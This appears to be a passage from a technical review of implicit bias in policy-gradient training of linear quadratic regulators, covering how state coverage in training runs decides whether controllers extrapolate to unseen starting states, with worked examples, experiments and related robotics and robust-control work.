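xₕᵀQxₕ + uₕᵀRuₕ

to the cost of a run. The target is the zero state. The matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target, and R sets the price of control effort, such as fuel. If Q is the identity matrix, for instance, the first term is the squared distance from the target. The number of steps in a run, H, is its horizon.

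The best control is a linear function of the state, so it is enough to search for a linear controller u = Kx. With a finite horizon, the best K may change from step to step, but a single K is enough in the problems below. Policy gradient here starts with K = 0 and lowers the average cost over the starting states used in training.

When A and B are known, engineers can compute the best K directly from a matrix equation, which gives theorists a correct answer to compare a learned controller with. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that policy gradient finds this answer when the horizon is infinite, even though the cost is not a convex function of K. Their proof rests on an inequality. If C(K) is the cost of a controller and K* is the optimal one, then

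C(K) − C(K*) ≤ ‖Σ_K*‖ / (σ_min(Σ₀)² · σ_min(R)) × ‖∇C(K)‖².

The left side is the excess cost. On the right, Σ_K* describes the states that the optimal controller visits, σ_min(Σ₀) measures how much the starting states vary in the direction where they vary least, and σ_min(R) is the smallest penalty on control in any direction. The excess cost must therefore shrink to zero as the gradient does. But if the starting states miss a direction, or if control in some direction carries no penalty, the denominator is zero and the inequality gives no bound.

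Fazel and colleagues assume that neither of these things happens. The training cost then has a single minimiser, which is optimal from every starting state. Razin (2024) points out in the talk *Analyses of Policy Gradient for Language Model Finetuning and Optimal Control* that implicit bias is irrelevant under such assumptions, since training has only one controller to find.

Later work has mostly kept assumptions of this kind. Hambly, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study finite horizons with random noise at every step and need extra conditions to ensure that the controlled state still varies in every direction. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) also assumes starting states that vary in every direction.

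### Making the problem underdetermined

Razin and colleagues removed both safeguards. They assume that

- control is free (R = 0);
- B is square and invertible, so the controller can push the state in any direction by any amount;
- the set S of training starts does not span the state space, so at least one direction is at right angles to all of them.

For simplicity they also take Q to be the identity and B to be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths.

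The cost of a run is now the sum of the squared lengths of its states. No controller can change the starting state, so the best possible run jumps to zero in one step and stays there. This happens when the control exactly cancels the drift, that is, when BKx₀ = −Ax₀. A controller therefore minimises the training cost if and only if

K x₀ = −B⁻¹A x₀ for every x₀ in S.

This condition determines K on the span of S but leaves it unconstrained in directions orthogonal to that span. Infinitely many controllers satisfy the condition, and they can act arbitrarily from a starting state in one of those directions.

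Deadbeat control means driving a state to zero in as few steps as possible, and engineers have applied it to uninterruptible power supplies and walking machines. Still, few machines can use unlimited control without penalty. Razin and colleagues present the setting mainly as a testbed, like underdetermined regression in supervised learning theory.

Penalizing control can remove the underdetermination. Suppose A moves the state from each direction to the next in a cycle, and the objective penalizes control as heavily as distance from the target (R = Q = I). With an infinite horizon, the optimal controller cancels only about 62% of the drift at each step, so the state moves on to the next direction at about 38% of its previous length. An optimal run from a single start therefore passes through every direction, and only one controller acts optimally in all of them. Razin and colleagues ran policy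 gradient on a finite-horizon version of this problem from different random initial controllers, and any two of the resulting controllers differed by at most 0.000027.

With R = 0, by contrast, an optimal run reaches zero after one step, so it never enters the other directions. Penalizing control doesn't always help either. If A is the identity, an optimal run shrinks along the line it started on, and many controllers remain optimal.

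### Scoring a controller on unseen starts

Let U be a set of unit vectors, at right angles to one another, that span the directions missing from S. Since the controller is linear, its actions on S and U determine its actions everywhere. Razin and colleagues score a controller on the starts in U in two ways. Their optimality measure is the average of

‖(A + BK)x₀‖²

over U, which is the squared length of the state after one step. Their cost measure is the average cost of whole runs from U, minus the lowest cost possible. Both are zero for the one controller that is optimal from every start, and neither depends on which vectors we pick to make up U.

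The baseline is a non-extrapolating controller, which acts optimally on S and outputs zero on every state in U. Dividing a trained controller's score by the baseline's gives 1 if training on S did not improve control from the unseen starting states, and 0 if the controller handles them perfectly.

### Training changes the controller only where its runs went

For a single training start, the gradient of the cost is

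∇J(K) = g₀x₀ᵀ + g₁x₁ᵀ + … + g_{H−1}x_{H−1}ᵀ,

where the x's are the states of the run, and gₕ is the slope of all later costs with respect to the control at step h. The final state is missing because no control applied there can affect the cost. With several training starts, the gradient is the average of such sums.

Every row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the visited states. If a vector v is orthogonal to all of them, each product xₕᵀv is zero, so the gradient times v is also zero. K starts at zero and changes only by multiples of such gradients, so Kv stays at zero as long as v remains orthogonal to every visited state. The argument is the same as for linear regression, with visited states in place of training inputs.

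Proposition 1 of Razin and colleagues shows that, at every iteration, the controller outputs zero on any state orthogonal to every state visited in training. If no run ever leaves the span of S, the controller scores exactly as badly as the baseline on the optimality measure, however long it trains. This holds for any square B and any positive semidefinite Q.

The proposition also includes a system in which runs never leave that span. Let A and B both be the identity, so that the state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. In the first run the controller does nothing, so the state stays at its starting point x₀. The gradient is then a multiple of x₀x₀ᵀ, so the update only changes how hard the controller pushes along x₀ when the state lies along x₀. Every later run therefore stays on the line through x₀. With several training starts, every run likewise stays within their span.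 From an unseen start of length 1, the trained controller does nothing, so the state stays at length 1. The optimality measure is 1, and the cost measure is H, one unit for each step. In this system, only training starts that span the whole space will help.

State coverage is how far the states visited during training spread beyond the starting states. Razin and colleagues call it exploration, but in reinforcement learning that word usually means trying out actions to learn about them. *CACTO-BIC* (2026), a paper on a method for training robot controllers, distinguishes exploration through random actions from exploration that steers towards unfamiliar or uncertain states. Here the runs spread because of the system's own dynamics and because partly trained controllers fail to prevent it, not because policy gradient explores in either of these ways.

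The inputs the controller computes with must overlap between training and testing, but these need not be the full physical state. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that starts at one of two locations and immediately sees a sign telling it to go left or right. In testing it starts at two other locations, from which it can reach none of the states it could reach in training. A policy that looks up its action from the sign alone still works at any distance from the goal, because the signs are the same as in training. A policy that looks up its action from the whole history of observations and actions soon does no better than chance, because the longer histories never occurred in training.

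### A two-dimensional example

The smallest system that does spread its runs is simple enough to work out by hand. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The matrix A swaps them, so an uncontrolled state goes from e₁ to e₂ and back. B is the identity, every training run starts at e₁, and the horizon is 2. In the first run, K is zero, the states are e₁, e₂ and e₁, and the cost is 3. The lowest possible cost is 1.

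Only two of the four entries of K change in training. Let k be the entry that produces control along e₂ when the state is e₁, and let m be the entry that produces control along e₁ when the state is e₂. One step then takes e₁ to (1 + k)e₂ and e₂ to (1 + m)e₁, so the cost of a run from e₁ is

J = 1 + (1 + k)² + (1 + k)²(1 + m)².

If k = −1, the cost is 1 whatever m is, so the training problem determines k but not m. Behaviour from e₂ does depend on m, and the optimality measure there is (1 + m)². The ideal value of m is −1. The baseline controller has m = 0, so its optimality measure is 1.

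Training begins at k = m = 0, where the slope of J is 4 with respect to k and 2 with respect to m. One update with step size 1/4 gives k = −1 and m = −1/2, so Ke₁ = −e₂ and Ke₂ = −e₁/2. The training cost is now at its minimum, so both slopes are zero and training stops. On the unseen starting state e₂, the score has fallen from 1 to 1/4.

The entry m changed because the first run passed through e₂, where a push against the drift would have lowered the cost of the next state. The gradient therefore had a nonzero component for that push. If A is the identity instead, the first run stays at e₁, so the gradient with respect to the controller's response to e₂ is zero at every iteration, and the score on e₂ remains 1.

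The slope with respect to m is 2(1 + k)²(1 + m), which vanishes as k approaches −1. Policy gradient therefore improves the controller's response to e₂ only while the controller is still suboptimal from e₁. If training begins at k = −1 and m = 0, the controller is already optimal from e₁, so policy gradient changes nothing and the response to e₂ never improves. Copying an optimal expert's actions from e₁, starting from k = m = 0, would give the same values. A controller that is already optimal from its training starts can therefore end up worse from other starts than one that begins policy gradient training at k = m = 0.

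Unlike in linear regression, the step size also affects the result. With infinitely small steps, k and m follow a smooth curve that we can solve for exactly, and the score on e₂ ends at about 0.57 instead of 0.25. The difference arises because the slope for m shrinks faster than the slope for k as k improves. A single large step uses the initial slopes throughout, while small steps also use the later slopes, which change m less relative to k.

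### More dimensions and longer runs

Proposition 2 covers the same kind of system in any number of dimensions, D. The matrix A is now a "shift" that moves e₁ to e₂, e₂ to e₃ and so on, with the last direction, e_D, moving back to e₁. Training uses only the starting state e₁. The horizon H is a multiple of D, which keeps the formulas short, and the step size is 1/(H²/D + H).

In the first run, the state cycles through all D directions H/D times. The shift preserves length, so every state in this run has length 1. A small push against the drift at step h shortens all H − h later states equally, and the slope for that push is proportional to H − h. Earlier controls therefore receive larger corrections than later ones. The run is at e₁ at steps 0, D, 2D and so on, and it always reaches e_d exactly d − 1 steps later. When we add up the corrections, the updated controller cancels a fraction

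1 − 2(d − 1)/(H + D)

of the drift from e_d. For e₁ this fraction is 1, so the training cost is already at its minimum and training ends after a single update. For the other directions some drift remains, and it is largest for e_D, which the run reaches last. Squaring what remains and averaging over the unseen directions gives the ratio of the trained controller's score to the baseline's. Razin and colleagues bound this ratio by

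4(D − 1)²/(H + D)²,

and the same bound holds for the cost measure.

The two-dimensional example meets the bound exactly, since 4/(2 + 2)² = 1/4. With H = 8 and the step size the proposition prescribes (1/40), the ratio is 4/100 = 0.04. In higher dimensions the bound is looser than the exact average. For D = 5, the exact ratio on the optimality measure is 0.3 at a horizon of 5, 0.048 at 20, and 0.0027 at 100. This ratio goes to zero as the horizon grows, because being a few steps late matters less in a long run. The controller does better on the cost measure, with a ratio of about 0.15 at a horizon of 5, because it shortens the state again at every later step.

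Razin and colleagues also ran experiments on both kinds of system, with five dimensions and a horizon of 5. As the theory predicts, the trained controllers did not extrapolate at all in the identity system and extrapolated substantially but imperfectly in the shift system.

The cost function also affects how well the controller extrapolates. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that only the e₁ component of the state costs anything. The cost of a run becomes

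J = 1 + (1 + k)²(1 + m)².

The slopes for k and m are now equal, and with a step size of 1/2 a single update sets both to −1. The controller is then perfect from every start, after a run of only two steps. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in any number of dimensions, at any horizon divisible by D, if e₁ is the only direction with a cost. They explain the result by credit assignment, meaning how the gradient attributes a cost to the earlier controls. With only e₁ penalised, each cycle has one cost, which is attributed equally to every control in the cycle. Under the ordinary cost, the control at e₁ also gets credit for the costs at e₂, e₃ and the rest, so it reaches its ideal value before the others do, and the controller in this system extrapolates less well than when the cost measures only e₁.

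### The learned controller is not the smallest one

If policy gradient behaved like gradient descent in linear regression, it would end at the minimum-norm optimal controller. Razin and colleagues prove that this controller is always the non-extrapolating baseline. Any other optimal controller equals the baseline plus a matrix that acts only on directions orthogonal to S. This matrix is orthogonal to the baseline, so by Pythagoras adding it can only increase the norm.

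Policy gradient does not end there in the shift system. In the two-dimensional example, every optimal controller that training can reach has k = −1, so its squared norm is 1 + m². The baseline's squared norm is 1, and the learned controller's is 1.25. All the controllers in the table have the minimal training cost.

| Controller | m | Score on the unseen start e₂ | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
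| Minimum-norm (the baseline) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned, H = 2, very small steps | −0.25 | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| Learned, H = 2, step size 1/4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Learned, H = 8, step size 1/40 | −0.8 | 0.04 | 1.64 |
| Perfect | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The better a controller in this table does from e₂, the larger its norm. In the setting of Proposition 2, the learned controller's squared norm exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the dimension D.

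Only part of the regression argument carries over, because the updates now stay within the span of the visited states, which can be larger than the span of S. If it is larger, it contains many optimal controllers, and which one policy gradient reaches depends on the course of training. If the two spans coincide, as in the identity system, the regression argument applies in full, and policy gradient ends at the minimum-norm controller whenever it reaches the minimal training cost. The minimum-norm rule therefore holds in exactly the cases where the controller fails to extrapolate.

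Visited states also differ from ordinary training examples. A regression on the ideal controls at both e₁ and e₂ would end at m = −1, but policy gradient with a horizon of 2 stops at m = −1/2 because the runs no longer visit e₂ once the controller handles e₁. Razin and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity.

Designers often add a weight penalty to keep parameters small. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient of the training cost with respect to m is zero once k has reached −1. If we then add a small penalty on the squared norm of K, almost nothing else affects m, and the penalty slowly shrinks it towards zero. The controller would gradually lose its ability to handle e₂, but a designer who watched only the training runs would not notice, because the training cost would hardly change.

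### Choosing where to start

If coverage decides how well a controller extrapolates, designers can improve extrapolation by choosing which starting states to train on. Razin and colleagues hope for practical methods of finding the starts that help most. In a linear system, one natural criterion is that the states visited without control, x₀, Ax₀, A²x₀ and so on, span the state space. The start e₁ meets this criterion in the shift system, but no single start does in an identity system with more than one dimension.

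For many systems in between, the choice of starting state matters. Suppose A leaves e₁ unchanged and halves e₂. A run from e₁ or e₂ stays on its own axis, so training on it does not lower the error on the other axis. A run from (1, 1) moves to (1, 1/2), and these two states span the plane. With B equal to the identity and a horizon of 2, a small first step of policy gradient from (1, 1) also lowers the error in the direction orthogonal to (1, 1).

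Spanning the space does not guarantee a good controller. Proposition 1 shows only that a controller cannot extrapolate without this coverage, and Proposition 2 shows that coverage is enough in one purpose-built system. Neither shows that it is enough in random or nonlinear systems.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often choose starting states deliberately, though usually to speed up learning. *CACTO-BIC* lists criteria from earlier work, including how sensitive the system is at a state, how familiar the state is, how uncertain the learner is about it, and how far its predicted value is from what the learner then observes. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) compared several ways of choosing starts. Learning was far slower when starts were drawn evenly from recorded demonstrations, or when states near the goal were favoured, than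 when starts were chosen based on how safe each state is. Neither of the slower methods learned a good policy within the training budget, and their policies were also much less robust. The choice of starts clearly mattered, but slow learning alone could explain the poor robustness, so the experiment does not test coverage.

Noise can also provide coverage. Fazel and colleagues note that random disturbances in the dynamics can replace varied starting states in their analysis. In the identity system, for example, a random push would occasionally move the state off its line, and the gradient would then have a component in the new direction. But noise may not act directly on every part of the state. In an example from Hambly and colleagues, a controller sells off a holding of shares. Random shocks move the share price, but the number of shares held changes only when the controller sells.

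All of this relies on the controller being linear, so that what it learns at one state applies in proportion along the whole line through that state and zero, on both sides of zero. This isn't guaranteed for a ReLU controller. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) analyses an LQR problem with a single state variable, where the network amounts to two separate gains, one for positive states and one for negative states. Even in one dimension, such a controller would presumably need training runs on both sides of zero.

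## Does the result hold for random systems, nonlinear machines and neural-network controllers?

The identity and shift systems are extremes, because runs in the first never leave the directions they started in, while runs in the second visit every direction in turn. Razin and colleagues also studied linear systems with random dynamics, and a simulated pendulum and quadcopter controlled by neural networks. In all of these, policy gradient improved control from starting states it had not trained on. But the theorem for random systems is very weak, and the neural-network experiments do not establish how much of the improvement comes from state coverage.

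### Random linear systems

Razin and colleagues make a random system by drawing each entry of A independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions. With this scaling, one step without control preserves the state's squared length on average. In the simplest case, training uses a single starting state x₀ of length 1.

Without control, a run visits x₀, Ax₀, A²x₀ and so on. With probability 1, the first D of these states span the whole space. They fail to span it only if the square matrix with these states as its columns has determinant zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the entries of A, and it is nonzero for some matrices, such as a shift whose cycle begins at x₀. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero, just as a random point in the plane almost never lands on a given curve.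 So if the horizon H is at least D, a random system meets, with probability 1, the condition that Proposition 1 shows is necessary for extrapolation.

Theorem 1 concerns the controller after a single update from K = 0. It requires a horizon of at least 2 and a step size η of at most

1 / (4DH(H − 1)(4H − 1)!!),

where the double exclamation mark means the product of all odd numbers up to 4H − 1. The controller's expected optimality measure, divided by that of the non-extrapolating baseline, is then at most

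1 − η · H(H − 1)/D.

The term H(H − 1)/D can be read as a count of the later costs that pushes can reduce, scaled by how much of a state lies in an unseen direction. After the start, the run visits H − 1 more states at which a push can reduce later costs, and pairing each of these states with every cost that follows it gives H(H − 1)/2 pairs, half the numerator. The numerator is divided by D because a random state has, on average, 1/D of its squared length along any one unseen direction.

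The guaranteed improvement is tiny. For D = H = 5, the double factorial is 654,729,075, so the largest permitted step is about 4 × 10⁻¹², and the ratio is guaranteed to fall from 1 by at least about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The theorem proves the direction of the effect but gives practically no information about its size.

A second part of the theorem covers most random systems, rather than the average over them. To hold for 90% of systems, it needs about 12,600 dimensions at a horizon of 2 and about 800 billion at a horizon of 5. Both parts assume normally distributed entries, and neither covers later updates or the cost of whole runs.

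The experiments give a better idea of how much the controllers extrapolate. Razin and colleagues trained with D = H = 5 on some of the coordinate directions and tested on the rest, using 20 random seeds. Their step size was 0.001, about 260 million times what the theorem permits, and they ran 100,000 updates. Controllers for random systems extrapolated substantially but imperfectly, usually less well than controllers for the shift system. The theory does not explain this gap, or why extrapolation improved markedly when B and the cost matrix Q were random too.

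The pattern held with 40 dimensions and a horizon of 40. With five dimensions, lengthening the horizon from 5 to 8 improved extrapolation, as the analysis of the shift system predicts. However, training became unreliable at much longer horizons.

### Estimated gradients

The theorem and these experiments use exact gradients. Most reinforcement learning has to estimate them from sampled runs, and Razin and colleagues leave that case to future work.

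Later LQR theory does treat training with gradients estimated from sampled data, but it studies how training approaches the lowest cost. Song, Gros and Iannelli (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression*, correct a bias that arises when gradients are estimated by least squares from noisy data. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) analyses training with biased estimates, and *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) also treats updates from sampled data. If many controllers share the lowest cost, convergence to it does not determine which of them training reaches.

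Estimating gradients from samples could well affect which controller is learned. An algorithm typically estimates a gradient by varying the actions or the controller's parameters at random and comparing the resulting costs. In the identity system, this variation could provide coverage, as random disturbances can, so the complete failure in Proposition 1 may be due partly to the use of exact gradients.

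### A pendulum and a quadcopter

For the nonlinear problems, Razin and colleagues used ReLU networks of depth 4 and width 50 as controllers. In the pendulum problem, the state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the controller applies a torque to bring it upright and keep it there. Training used two starts at rest, one about 29 degrees to each side of upright. The five test starts were also at rest but lower, including one hanging straight down. After 100 steps (five simulated seconds), the learned controller had the pendulum within 0.05 radians of upright from every test start.

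Razin and colleagues also tested whether every network that handles the two training starts must handle the others. They trained a comparison controller of the same size, adding a term to the training objective that rewarded it for bringing the pendulum from the test starts to the wrong target, hanging straight down. This controller still balanced the pendulum from both training starts, but from all five test starts it left the pendulum hanging. So the training starts and the architecture do not guarantee good behaviour from other starts, yet ordinary training produced a controller that behaved well there. The comparison does not show how common the bad solutions are, because Razin and colleagues deliberately trained the controller to find one.

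The quadcopter's state consists of 12 numbers, which describe its position, its tilt angles and how fast each is changing. The controller sets the speeds of four motors, and the target is to hover at a height of 1 metre. In training, the quadcopter started at heights of 0.75 to 1.25 metres, with some starts 0.25 metres off to one side. In testing, it started at 0.5 metres. The table shows where it was after 50 steps, or one simulated second.

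| Start (x, y, height) | Final height, policy gradient | Final vertical velocity, policy gradient | Final height, comparison controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| (0.25, 0, 0.5) | 1.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| (0, 0.25, 0.5) | 1.04 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| (−0.25, 0, 0.5) | 0.50 | −3.19 | −0.02 |
| (0, −0.25, 0.5) | 0.88 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation in both problems as near-perfect, judging by average costs relative to the comparison controller's. That description fits the pendulum better than the quadcopter, which ended one of its five runs tilted and falling at more than 3 metres per second. The learned behaviour was evidently asymmetric even though the training starts were symmetric from side to side.

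They explain that falling takes the system through more states during training. An untrained network outputs values near zero, which for the pendulum means almost no torque, so it falls and swings through the lower angles. For the quadcopter, zero output means half the maximum motor speed. Given the simulation's constants, this produces thrust equal to only about 56% of its weight, so it sinks through the lower heights early in training.

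Performance got worse with distance. In a second experiment with the same training starts, Razin and colleagues added five test starts at 0.25 metres. From each of them, the quadcopter was still falling at 1.4 to 3.1 metres per second when the run ended. The comparison controller did worse, ending near the ground from every test start.

A third experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The training starts were at the target or half a metre to one side of it, and the test starts were up to 1.25 metres to the side. Falling does not carry a quadcopter sideways, yet the controller brought it to within 0.2 metres of the target from every test start. The quadcopter was still moving at about 0.9 to 3.5 metres per second at the end, so it was not hovering, but the controller had clearly learned to steer it in the right direction. Razin and colleagues conclude that nonlinear systems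 need a better measure of exploration than whether a run visits a given state.

These experiments also test a different kind of novelty from the LQR theory, which concerns directions missing from the training starts. The pendulum's test starts lie in the same direction from the target as its training starts, only further out, and the same is true of the quadcopter's if we consider all combinations of its training positions. In a linear system, a linear controller that was optimal on the training starts would already be optimal on such test starts, regardless of coverage. The experiments also include no nonlinear counterpart of the identity system, in which runs fail to spread and extrapolation fails as a result. They are good evidence that training can favour good solutions over bad ones, but weaker evidence that coverage is the reason. The quadcopter was also trained with Adam, which can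 have a different bias from plain gradient descent.

### Does coverage explain the failures of deep reinforcement learning?

Neural networks trained with reinforcement learning often perform badly from unfamiliar starting states. Razin and colleagues cite several older studies for this, including *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) and *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The problem persists in recent robotics research. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as screwing in a table leg. Three standard methods that use demonstrations succeeded much less often when small forces disturbed the starting state.

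Narrow coverage is a plausible cause of some failures. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. An agent starts at one end of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting end and background colour, so along the best paths the agent can choose the right move from the colour alone. An agent trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, learned all four tasks but failed when the background was a new colour. When training also started from the other ends of the cross in each colour, the colour no longer predicted the right move, and the agent did much better on the new colour.

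Coverage works differently here than in LQR. No training run showed the new colour, so the agent never practised in the test states. The additional states helped because a policy that relied on colour now did badly in training. The training problem was therefore less underdetermined, and the learned policy depended less on implicit bias.

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect in mazes. Agents trained from 40 starting states did better on new ones if their stored experience was more diverse, even when the new maze had a layout that no training run could have reached.

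Other failures have little to do with coverage. One method that Yin and colleagues tested succeeded only inconsistently on starting states from its own training distribution. Implicit bias does not explain this failure, because the method had not solved the training problem.

Changed dynamics are a separate problem. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) notes that policies optimised for one set of dynamics often fail badly under another, for example when a braking manoeuvre that suits a light robot makes a heavier one crash. The same can happen in LQR, even to a controller that works perfectly from every starting state. Take a system with one state variable, x′ = ax + u. If a = 1.1, the controller u = −1.1x brings every state to zero in one step. If a is actually −1.1, the same controller turns x into −2.2x, so the state more than doubles in size at every step, and training from more starting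 states would not change this.

A learner that first builds a model of its surroundings can have similar problems. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained world models, which predict what happens next, in one room and tested them in others. When the input was the agent's position and direction, errors grew as the positions moved further outside the training range. The result depended strongly on how the inputs encoded the surroundings.

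Some generalization gaps cannot be closed by any training algorithm. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) argues that an agent trained in only a few conditions cannot perform well in new ones without prior knowledge, such as the general form of the equations of motion. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point with an agent that has learned long division and now has to navigate, a task for which its training contains nothing relevant.

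### Choosing starts, penalising control and randomising the simulator

Razin and colleagues propose choosing starting states for training that improve extrapolation. Weltevrede and colleagues come close to testing this with a method called Explore-Go. At the start of each training episode, a separate policy explores for a random number of steps, ignoring reward. The agent then takes over from wherever that policy ended, and only the rest of the episode counts for training. In a set of four-room mazes, training on 200 tasks with Explore-Go improved agents' performance on 200 other tasks whose combination of doorways and goal they had never seen. The improvement appeared with PPO and also with DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action.

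Visiting more states did not always lead to better generalisation. A version of DQN that explored throughout training covered more of the maze than Explore-Go but generalised less well. Its estimates of future reward were also less accurate, and Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that the agent learns new false associations from wrong estimates in the additional states. They acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Explore-Go also adds starting states without selecting them for usefulness, so the experiments do not test whether a designer could choose a few especially useful ones.

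In robotics, the choice of starting states can determine whether a policy succeeds or fails completely. Yin and colleagues began simulated runs with the arm away from the object, close to it or holding it in the air, or with the object almost in place. The resulting policies succeeded from a much wider range of positions than the best method that used demonstrations, and strong disturbances barely affected them. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) trained an arm to insert a rod into a hole and left out one kind of starting state at a time. Success from the other kinds was 0% when training left out states near the goal, but stayed above 99% when it left out states in which the arm was still reaching for the rod.

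These robotics results are mainly about whether the robot can learn the task at all. Starts near the goal let the robot find the reward, and it then learns to succeed from progressively earlier stages. The rod experiment does not report success on the kind of start that training left out, which would test extrapolation. Still, if a designer can simulate a situation, training in it is safer than relying on extrapolation. When that isn't possible, *Prepare Before You Act* (2025) proposes having the robot rearrange an unfamiliar scene into a more familiar one before it begins the task.

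Penalising control can also help, as in the shift system, but it leaves the identity system underdetermined. A designer therefore cannot rely on a penalty to make up for poorly chosen initial states.

Domain randomisation, the usual remedy for changed dynamics, trains one policy on many simulators with different masses, friction and so on. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that policy gradient finds the controller with the lowest average cost over a set of sampled linear systems. But their proof requires that the matrices of any two systems differ by at most about two millionths. They also assume noise in every direction and a penalty on control. Under these conditions a single LQR problem has only one best controller, so implicit bias plays little part in their analysis.

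A simple controller may also be unable to stabilise all the randomised systems. A follow-up by Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, considers the two systems with a = 1.1 and a = −1.1. A controller u = kx stabilises the first only if k is below −0.1 and the second only if k is above 0.1, so no value of k works for both. A controller that remembers the previous state can stabilise both by applying −0.21 times that state. Without control, the state keeps its sign when a is positive and changes sign at every step when a is negative. In both systems it therefore has the same sign two steps later, so an input with the opposite sign to the previous state pushes the next state towards zero.

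## Do other reinforcement-learning algorithms have different biases?

Plain policy gradient changes a linear controller only in directions that it visits during training. Many widely used algorithms rescale that gradient or replace it with updates based on predictions of future reward, which can alter both the policies tried during training and the final policy.

### Staying within a robustness bound

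LQR scores a controller by its average cost, while robust control focuses on the worst case. The H-infinity norm of a controlled system is the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance. For a system that starts at its target, the norm is the square root of the largest possible ratio of the sum of the squared states and controls to the sum of the squared disturbances, with both sums taken over all steps.

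In the system x′ = x + u + w, w is the disturbance and the controller is u = −kx. If k is between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction, and the norm is √(1 + k²)/k. If k is above 1, the controller overshoots, and the worst disturbance changes sign at every step. The norm stays below 2 for k between about 0.58 and 1.21. Every controller in this range still brings the state to zero if the true system is actually x′ = ax + u, for any a between 0.5 and 1.5. This is a case of the small-gain theorem, by which a system with a norm below 2 stays stable under any stable unmodelled feedback that amplifies by less than 1/2.

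Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H-infinity Robustness Guarantee*, studied how to lower an upper bound on the average cost while keeping every controller within such a robustness limit. In ordinary LQR, the cost goes to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so an algorithm that keeps lowering the cost in small enough steps never reaches an unstable one. But the cost can stay finite at the edge of the robustness limit. In the example above, one of their cost functions is 2.32 at its minimum, near k = 0.76, and only 3.44 at the lower edge of the permitted range. An update can therefore lower the cost and still leave that range.

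Three policy-update methods use the same gradient, 2EΔ, in different ways. Here E is a correction to the controller, and Δ measures how strongly disturbances excite each direction of the state. Plain policy gradient uses the whole product, while natural policy gradient divides out Δ and moves the controller along E alone. The Gauss–Newton method divides out Δ and also divides by a matrix that reflects the curvature of the cost.

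Near the limit, Δ can become very large. Starting from k = 0.58, one natural policy gradient step with the largest step size the theory permits moves k to 0.83. A plain policy gradient step with the same step size moves it to 4.58, where the system is unstable. A much smaller step size avoids the problem here, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether plain policy gradient stays within the limit in general.

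They prove that the natural and Gauss–Newton methods keep the controller within the limit. If a controller meets the limit, a matrix certifies this. They show that a slightly altered version of this matrix certifies the next controller too, as long as the step size is below an explicit threshold. The algorithm therefore needs no projection step to move a controller back into the permitted set. They call this property implicit regularisation. It matters most for a machine that learns while it operates, because every intermediate controller has to be safe. The designer still has to choose the limit and supply a first controller that meets it.

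In a simulation with three state variables, the limit was 0.001% above the norm of the initial controller. All the methods converged, but plain policy gradient ran with a step size of 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of the step size for natural policy gradient.

This regularisation mostly affects the path of training, not its end point. There is only one optimal controller if disturbances reach every direction of the state. If they miss some directions, plain policy gradient can stop at any controller for which EΔ is zero, and there may be infinitely many. The natural and Gauss–Newton methods stop only where E itself is zero, and Zhang and colleagues prove that they converge to one particular optimum. So when disturbances miss some directions, the solution reached depends on the algorithm, which is an implicit bias in the usual sense.

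Unlike plain policy gradient, the correction E can change the controller's response to a direction that no run visits, because the formula for E contains the matrices A and B. A learner with only sampled runs does not know A and B, so it would have to estimate a matrix like Δ and invert it, which is impossible in a direction without data.

Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, extend the theory to problems that measure performance and robustness on different quantities. They assume disturbances in every direction and prove that any controller where the gradient is zero is globally optimal. Exactly one such controller exists when both measures use the same quantity, but otherwise there may be none. In their example, the system returns to its target unaided and the performance measure counts only control effort, so doing nothing is best.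 This is allowed when the robustness limit is 2. When the limit is 1, doing nothing would meet the limit exactly, but the robustness measure must stay strictly below it. Controllers can therefore keep improving by getting closer to doing nothing, and no allowed controller is optimal.

A well-chosen update can also preserve properties other than robustness. *Convergence of policy gradient methods for finite-horizon exploratory linear-quadratic control problems* (Giegrich, Reisinger and Zhang, 2022) shows that suitably rescaled gradients keep both the size of a continuous-time controller and the randomness of its actions within fixed bounds, again without projection.

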